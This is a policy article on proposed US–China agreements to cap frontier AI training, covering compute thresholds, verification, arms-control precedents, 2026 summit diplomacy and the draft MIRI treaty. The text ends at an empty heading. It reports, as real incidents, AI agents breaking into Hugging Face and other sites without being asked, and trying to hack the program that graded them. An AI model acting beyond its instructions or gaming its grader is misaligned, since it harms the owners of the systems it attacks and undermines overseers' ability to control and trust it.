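# International agreements to restrict frontier AI training among states with opposed political systems

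## What an agreement on frontier AI training would restrict

An international agreement on frontier AI training would be a treaty or looser pact in which states promise to keep the training of new AI systems within an agreed limit. Frontier AI training is the computation that produces or substantially improves the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Any such agreement would need to include the United States and China. Their companies lead the field, and their political systems are opposed, since the United States is a competitive democracy and China is a one-party state. By late November 2026, the two countries had not signed one.

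Researchers have written drafts, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under this treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation, track the chips used for training, and restrict some research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three components of such an agreement: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection.

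An agreement would restrict the development of AI systems more powerful than today's. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do now. The agreement would still affect current services, however. The chips that train new models also run existing ones, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres.

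### What a training run consumes

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, with less computation and a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

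Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one AI system. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one system.

Besides chips, a training run needs electricity, data and researchers. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. They can be built quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a shortest planned construction time of 12 months at that scale, and a shortest actual time of about four months for any frontier facility so far.

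Chips are the easiest of these inputs to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: outsiders can detect computing hardware, its owner can deny others the use of it, its capacity can be measured objectively, and very few firms can make it. On the last point, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty says that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. Data, algorithms and finished models have none of these properties, and anyone who holds a copy can make another.

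Policy analysts usually count AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a hundred thousand would cost around $3 billion. Training a single system costs less because the owner can use the chips for many runs. It is hard to buy that many chips without leaving a record somewhere.

Counting chips is less useful than it sounds, for two reasons. Most AI compute goes to inference, meaning the running of finished models for users, so an inspector who has found every chip in a building still has to establish what the chips are doing. Compute is also only a proxy for what a system can do, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, and it has become a less reliable one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from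 post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even under a cap set below common practice. A compute cap alone would therefore slow progress but not stop it, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research, a far less visible activity.

### The argument over a limit in 2026

Campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this made little sense then because models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI systems have begun to do a substantial share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move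 faster than developers can understand the results. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He offers no derivation for that forecast, and he competes with OpenAI. But the incident happened whether or not his forecast is right, and he admits to similar, less severe ones at Anthropic. Companies also seem unlikely to fix this by themselves. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back a model, its rivals can take its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Governments could require all their companies to slow down at once, but each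 government would then face the same problem with its foreign rivals.

Scher and colleagues would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, rather than just slow it. They want this because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human aims and because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. The survey is decent evidence that the concern isn't confined to a fringe, though opinions are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

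Opponents point to the benefits the world would give up. Amodei (2026) makes this argument against a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects AI to transform medicine. Rodriguez replies that society has barely begun to use the models it already has. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the case of a patient whose cure depends on a stronger model.

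Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would give China the competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw the American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China. President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

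If the US slowed its AI development, China's would slow somewhat too, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow the Americans closely. Gan (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a mathematical model in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from another group's scenario, so they don't count as independent confirmation. The fear of losing the lead looks exaggerated for a modest slowdown and well founded for a long unilateral halt. Better estimates may not settle the politics, though. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough,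 and no one had a clear answer.

Others doubt the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence for risks from future capabilities still rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and that governments that act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm. A panel in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) discussed whether fear of extinction crowds out more immediate threats. The safety report covers evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't include the Hugging Face attack. That attack strengthens the case that agents can act beyond their instructions on real networks, but it doesn't show that they could disempower humanity.

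### Staying out and cheating

Even if the United States and China want a limit, some states may never sign an agreement, and some that sign may break it. These problems have different remedies.

States bound by the agreement are parties; all others are non-parties. A non-party can train large systems openly without breaking any promise. It may also be a free rider, benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without restricting its own training. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up. Parties can respond with trade measures, mainly restrictions on selling controlled goods such as AI chips to non-parties, or with a compliance fund, through which richer parties cover poorer parties' compliance costs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out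 chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both. Its trade restrictions gave reluctant states a reason to join, and its fund helped to attract China, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

Neither tool detects cheating. Under the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric measurements helped expose it. In 2018, scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned since 2010, and a British environmental group traced them to illegal production in China. A secret training run emits nothing as distinctive, so parties would have to piece together evidence from chip sales, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Verification is how parties check that the others keep the rules. To be useful, it has to detect a violation within the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to go from visible compliance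 to a completed violation.

Hostile states can still agree on restrictions that serve them both. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the middle of the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. But hostility makes cheating a greater concern. Among friendly states, a broken promise leads to financial loss or embarrassment, whereas rival governments fear that a successful violation would give the other's political system a lasting advantage. Each therefore demands stronger proof of compliance, which requires evidence from inside the other's data centres. A list of those sites would help verify compliance, but it would be equally useful to a military planner or a spy. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, cited by Gan, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also endanger the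 state that provides it.

In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance takes resources worth no more than what either gains from cooperating. Even then, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, because neither side benefits from stopping alone. The model includes the resources used for monitoring but not the loss of security from being inspected, so the condition is harder for real adversaries to meet than it is in the model.

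Even without inspectors, a free press, an opposition and independent courts give outsiders some chance of learning that a democratic government has cheated, though the chance is modest if the programme is secret. A one-party state can suppress all three. The democratic side therefore has reason to ask for more intrusive inspection than it thinks it needs to offer, which the other side has reason to resent.

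### Earlier agreements between opposed systems

Democracies and authoritarian states have nevertheless bound themselves to common limits several times. The table lists the agreements that bear most closely on AI.

| Agreement | Date | What it restricts | Democratic members | Authoritarian members | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers, by size and total tonnage | United States, Britain, France | Italy (Fascist from late 1922); Japan (under growing military control in the 1930s) | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
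| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968, in force 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised powers | United States, Britain, France and most other democracies | Soviet Union, then Russia; China from 1992 | In force; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972, in force 1975 | Development, production and possession of biological weapons | United States, Britain and most other democracies | Soviet Union, then Russia; China from 1984 | In force, without an inspection system |
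| US–Soviet missile treaties and their US–Russian successor | ABM 1972, INF 1987, START I 1991, New START 2010 | Nuclear missiles and missile defences | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia | None in force; New START, the last, expired in February 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987, in force 1989 | Production, consumption and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals | United States, European democracies, Japan, India | Soviet Union, then Russia; China | In force, with universal membership and five amendments |
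| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993, in force 1997 | Development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons | United States, European democracies, Japan, India | Russia, China, Iran | In force; Egypt and North Korea remain outside |

Several of the older agreements contain a withdrawal clause, which sets when a party may leave and how much notice it must give. AI combines features that those agreements dealt with separately. Finke compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear and biological weapons, and the short-term economic gain given up to the sacrifice that environmental rules require.

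Treaties on warships and missiles covered weapons that belonged to governments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also cover civilian industry, but they forbid weapons while allowing reactors and fertiliser plants to operate. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in frontier AI, because the same system that writes a company's software may also be able to break into a rival's network.

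The Montreal Protocol is the closest commercial parallel, since it regulated a product that companies sold to consumers. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's production and consumption of the main chemicals it covered, and US industry resisted controls. But there were few manufacturers, only 15 by a count the Stimson Center repeats, and they went on to research alternatives they could sell instead, whereas nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI system.

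Another difference is how quickly the technology changes. Parties to the Montreal Protocol review its controls at least every four years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported in early 2024 that the compute used to train notable AI models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in the four years that can pass between reviews.

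Finally, part of what an AI agreement would control is intangible, because a trained model is a file. If a party completes a forbidden run and copies the weights, inspectors who seize the chips a month later prevent the next run, but the copies of the forbidden model remain. By contrast, a navy that scraps a battleship no longer has it and would need years to build another.

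## Finding out what each government would accept

The United States and China held official talks on AI in 2026. Based on what either government has disclosed, the talks have covered incidents, testing and military use, but not limits on the computation used for training. A negotiator who wants such a limit therefore has to infer each side's position from what it has agreed to, what it has rejected and what it has left out of its own account of the talks.

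### The three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation in the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

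Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi came to Washington. US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on military affairs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Because the same officials handle tariffs and AI, they could exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. But a breakdown over trade could also end the AI talks, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

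At the Washington summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that if an American company's AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a fast way to assure Beijing that no American official had ordered an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash?) and who would answer at each end.

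In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced a second understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

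Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, sources had already described the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*), and in early December Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (Vesti.ru, *Трамп*). They may spend little time on AI, though, because Reuters expects them to make decisions on tariff cuts and the truce there (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

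### What the two governments wrote down

The two governments have described their relationship in slightly different words. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit calls for strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) used the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The addition of "respect" could matter for inspections, because Beijing generally uses the word to mean that other states should leave its political system alone. In May, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, found a similar gap, with the United States emphasising transactions and China emphasising status and rules of conduct.

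The September texts match more closely. Both announce the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but they differ on what to call the technology. The Trump administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, where others say AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept writing "AI". The term would cause trouble in a treaty because the MIRI draft uses "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, whereas American officials use it for all AI, including today's chatbots. The parties would have to define "SI", since a promise to restrict it would otherwise mean almost nothing.

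The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), came out the same day. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the Chinese account, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or military AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

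For now, that understanding rests on Bessent's report of a conversation, and he gave two different versions of the rule. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would let AI act alone in minor actions. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

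In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is a precedent for other promises about how armed forces use AI. Such promises are worth having, but either government could keep them and still train a model of any size.

### What each side has rejected

Trump has rejected strong regulation several times, most recently in Shenzhen. But after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

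This is the closest thing on the public record to an American condition for an agreement. A compute cap below what American companies already plan to use would probably not meet it, because investors have priced in the growth they expect from those plans. A cap somewhat above current plans might meet it but would not restrict anyone for a while.

Bessent objects on security grounds. He says that the United States "must stay ahead" and that dangerous Chinese models are behind AI-based attacks. He thinks the best defence is for American companies to keep working at the frontier. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral American slowdown. It is weaker against a limit that also bound Chinese developers, because such a limit would slow the improvement of the models attackers use. Even then it has some force, since attackers could keep using existing models, and stronger American models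 might help to stop them.

Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. Neither activity would commit the United States to slower development.

China's official position is less clear. In his Shenzhen remarks, Xi did not propose slowing training. The most promising statement comes from Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who said on 23 October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not say what the rules should restrict. The phrase Chinese officials repeat most is "human control", which describes a result. A government could sincerely endorse it and still believe that its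 own companies can keep ever larger models under control.

Beijing has been clearer about the conditions it dislikes. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, according to elbalad.news' *الصين*. American chip export rules, which Washington tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, are an obvious target of that complaint. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably resist a training limit that left those rules in place.

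Some Chinese commentators also distrust the American interest in talks. They said in July that Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials say their country is comfortably ahead. If each side believes the other is negotiating from weakness, each has a reason to hold out for better terms.

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what a government would sign. Leaders exaggerate their refusals to improve their bargaining position, and Trump made conflicting remarks in Shenzhen within about a day. The written texts deserve more weight because officials on both sides had to approve them, but so far they commit the two governments only to talking.

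### Whether talks and hotlines lead to limits

War on the Rocks classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident doesn't grow into a war. Such a measure commits a state to sharing information or answering a call, whereas a limit requires it to give up something it could otherwise do. The September agreements don't restrain anyone's AI development and provide no means of verification or enforcement.

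Many people hope that small steps like these will lead to larger ones, and the Cold War gives some support for that hope. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. They signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea in 1972, in the same week as the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, about three months before they signed the INF Treaty on missiles.

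The steps in each of these pairs came too close together for the first to have done much to cause the second. Something else probably caused both. The missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, détente was at its height in 1972, and in 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race. A hotline with China would not by itself start a similar process.

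The history of conventional forces in Europe gives better evidence that one step can prepare another. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the two blocs agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, they strengthened those rules and accepted inspections on the ground. In 1990, after their armed forces had had several years' practice in hosting inspectors from the other side, they signed a treaty that capped tanks, artillery and aircraft. Much of this was again due to Gorbachev. The sequence also took fifteen years, which is far too slow for AI.

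Other measures have not led to further agreement. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their risk reduction centres to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. No treaty limiting cyber operations followed. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European confidence-building agreement called for. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. With AI, both governments could then point to their dialogue when asked why they haven't agreed a limit.

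Measures are most likely to help if they produce something that a limit on training would need. With an incident channel, each government knows whom to call, but it does not learn how many chips the other has or how they are being used. Exchanging test methods would be more useful, because governments need an agreed way to decide which systems a limit covers.

Negotiators could use even the incident channel as a small test of what each government would disclose. They could ask each side to define an incident and to name the company and model involved whenever one occurs. A government that refuses to share this much would also refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. If both agree, they will have taken a small step towards disclosure, but they will still be far from accepting inspection.

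### Whether a limit is out of reach

In an interview with AFP before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks gives several reasons for a similar view. New START has expired, and the great powers show little interest in new treaties. AI's many civilian uses would make cheating hard to detect. Nobody knows how large the military advantage from better AI will be, so governments hesitate to give up part of it in advance.

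Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve discussions with China. The same confidence probably makes a limit harder to agree on, because a leader who thinks he is winning has little reason to stop the race. China worries that if it accepted a common cap while behind, it might stay behind for as long as the cap lasted. The cap would have to come with something that eased both concerns.

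Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, doubts that summits can change much. He called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but expected it to bring no substantive change in relations. The chip dispute supports his view, since China threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions in the same week that Xi greeted Trump at the airport.

The American and Chinese leaders have, however, both said publicly that AI needs some restraint, and they have met three times in seven months. They also both fear accidents. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the two countries during the American operation against Iran in the spring. A Chinese government paper had already recognised in 2021 that military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

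American politics is also shifting, in more than one direction. After Republican losses in the midterm elections, a new Congress takes office in January. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats to push hard for strict controls on AI chips, which would irritate Beijing. Ansari does not speak for her party, which may well unite around chip controls long before it unites around a pause.

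Chan's forecast is the safer one for the next year, but it depends on present conditions, which a serious accident could change quickly. The US-Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After a similar crisis involving AI, leaders may want an agreement within weeks, and they will be more likely to get a good one if their officials have already worked out definitions and inspection procedures.

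### Europe, the UN and states without frontier developers

The European Union already regulates the most capable models, but it doesn't limit their training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Officials who have applied these rules know how to ask companies for their training compute, which would help them enforce a cap. The EU also includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, so it has more influence over the supply of chips than you would expect from its AI companies.

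The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together to discuss policy. The Assembly confined both to non-military matters, and neither can impose rules on a state.

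China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and its spokesperson repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes a UN-run training limit very hard to imagine while he is president. The Scientific Panel could still help in a smaller way. If Washington and Beijing distrust each other's estimates of the danger, they may find it easier to accept one from a panel that neither controls.

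Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they would lose little directly from a cap, and they are exposed to accidents they can't prevent. But many also want the technology. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, and Fu told the Security Council that every state has a right to use technology for peaceful purposes. He was stating China's position, though, and these countries might describe their own differently.

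Countries outside the G20 have few chances to say what they would accept where the two powers meet. Trump has invited leaders from outside the G20 to Miami, but said they would probably not get to speak, according to Amar Ujala's *फ्लोरिडा में जी-20 शिखर सम्मेलन* (2026). If a limit were negotiated in such a setting, these countries would see the text only once it was finished. Some would sign it anyway, and others would ask what they were getting in return.

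### What each would want and fear

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published the terms on which it would accept a limit on AI training, so the entries below are inferences. The last column gives the evidence for each.

| Government | What it would want from a training limit | What it would fear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep its lead; fewer powerful Chinese models in the hands of attackers; strong proof of Chinese compliance | A secret Chinese training run; large losses for American companies; a global regulator with power over them | Fairly good: Trump's and Bessent's public remarks, though Trump's conflict |
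| China | Equal standing in writing the rules; easier access to chips; AI that stays under state control | Permanent second place; inspections that serve as espionage; a slowdown designed to contain it | Moderate: official statements on rules and barriers, but none on a training limit |
| European Union | A seat at the negotiations; foreign developers held to duties like those in its own law | A bargain between two powers that ignores it; a cap that keeps European developers behind | Weak: mostly inferred from the AI Act |
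| States without frontier developers | Protection from accidents abroad; access to useful models; a say through the UN | Lasting dependence on a few suppliers; barriers to peaceful uses | Weak: partly from China's statements about their rights |

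## Choosing what to limit and at what level

Proposals to limit frontier AI usually cap training compute. An agreement could also limit the chips a country holds, the capabilities a model shows in tests, or certain kinds of research. States that want to keep competing will shift their effort to whatever the treaty doesn't limit, so choosing what to limit matters as much as choosing the level.

### Compute, chips or capabilities

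Developers can calculate training compute before a run starts because they know how many chips they will use and for how long. But a state under a compute cap would move researchers onto algorithms and data, which the cap doesn't count, and run its models for longer on each question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if the extra running time made models dangerous, governments might have to monitor their use as well as their training. It adds that running models this way may require large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

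Chips are easier to count than training runs because they remain after a run has finished. But most of them serve ordinary users, so a limit low enough to prevent frontier training would also prevent much harmless use. A state could evade a limit on the number of chips by buying better ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a 2025 estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, at which rate a fixed budget would buy 3.7 times as much after five years. Counting in H100-equivalents solves that problem but doesn't stop governments from stockpiling chips before the limit takes effect, which Barnett thinks some might do.

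People worry about what AI systems can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit these capabilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before training it, and by the time it can be tested, the weights already exist and someone can copy them.

Test results are also hard to turn into a legal limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 standard AI tests, or benchmarks. The scale predicts most scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model could therefore stay under a general limit and still be very good at one dangerous skill. Scores also depend on the instructions, supporting software and computation that testers give the model, so a developer could lower a model's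 score by choosing weak settings.

Such a scale would be more useful as an alarm. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. A treaty body could open an inquiry based on such a detection, but it would need more evidence before accusing a government.

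The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives capabilities this supporting role. Its technical body may pause a permitted training run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

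### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

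A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set their main cap below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe the cap as only slightly below that level, but their examples, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about three, four and five times the cap.

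Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one that would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two with a limit of 10²⁷. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites another with a threshold of 10²¹, a millionth of the highest figure. Andrea Miotti is an author of proposals at both ends of that range. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so each number is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept.

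Washington would accept a high cap more readily than a low one, but even a high cap would soon restrict training. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest runs would reach a cap set at ten times the current largest run after about 17 months.

The effect of a limit also depends on how operations are counted. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by changing the number format.

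A larger gap in the draft is that Articles II and IV limit each training run without saying whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could argue that a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each need no permission, although together they would come close to the prohibited total. A treaty should count all the training that has gone into a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from.

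### How long a violation would take

The time needed for a training run follows from a simple formula:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table uses that speed and a utilisation of 40%.

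| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9.5 months |

The first column matters because the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Their times are shorter than those in the table because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. On the same assumptions, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, and so make a prohibited modification to an existing model, in about 73 days. Lowering the cluster limit to eight chips,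 which the draft mentions as an option, would only double that time.

The operator of a large data centre could exceed the main cap in seven hours by switching 100,000 chips from serving users to training. Inspectors who came once a week would probably arrive after the run had finished. The seven-hour estimate leaves out preparation and failed attempts, but a violator could do much of the preparation without breaking the cap. Large sites would therefore need either continuous monitoring or a technical barrier that prevents the chips from being used for training.

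But a violator could cross the cap well before building a dangerous system. If danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 chips would need nine and a half months to get there. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the run would become illegal early on, and the other parties could use most of that time to respond, whereas a cap of 10²⁷ would give no warning. The best argument for a low cap is that the useful warning time depends on the gap between the cap and the level at which training becomes dangerous.

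An agreement could also limit the speed of a cluster. Unlike a cap on total compute, a speed limit guarantees a minimum warning time before a large run finishes. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the two proposals that prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP also limit speed, one to 10²⁰ FLOP per second and the other to 10¹⁹ (roughly 100,000 and 10,000 H100s). A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 116 days at the higher limit and just over three years at the lower one.

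States could get around a speed limit by spreading one training run over several smaller clusters. Barnett considers this one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. The MIRI draft tries to prevent it by treating chips as a single cluster if they share a site, work on a task together or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. It also counts their total memory. These rules would need to be revised if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

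### How a fixed cap weakens

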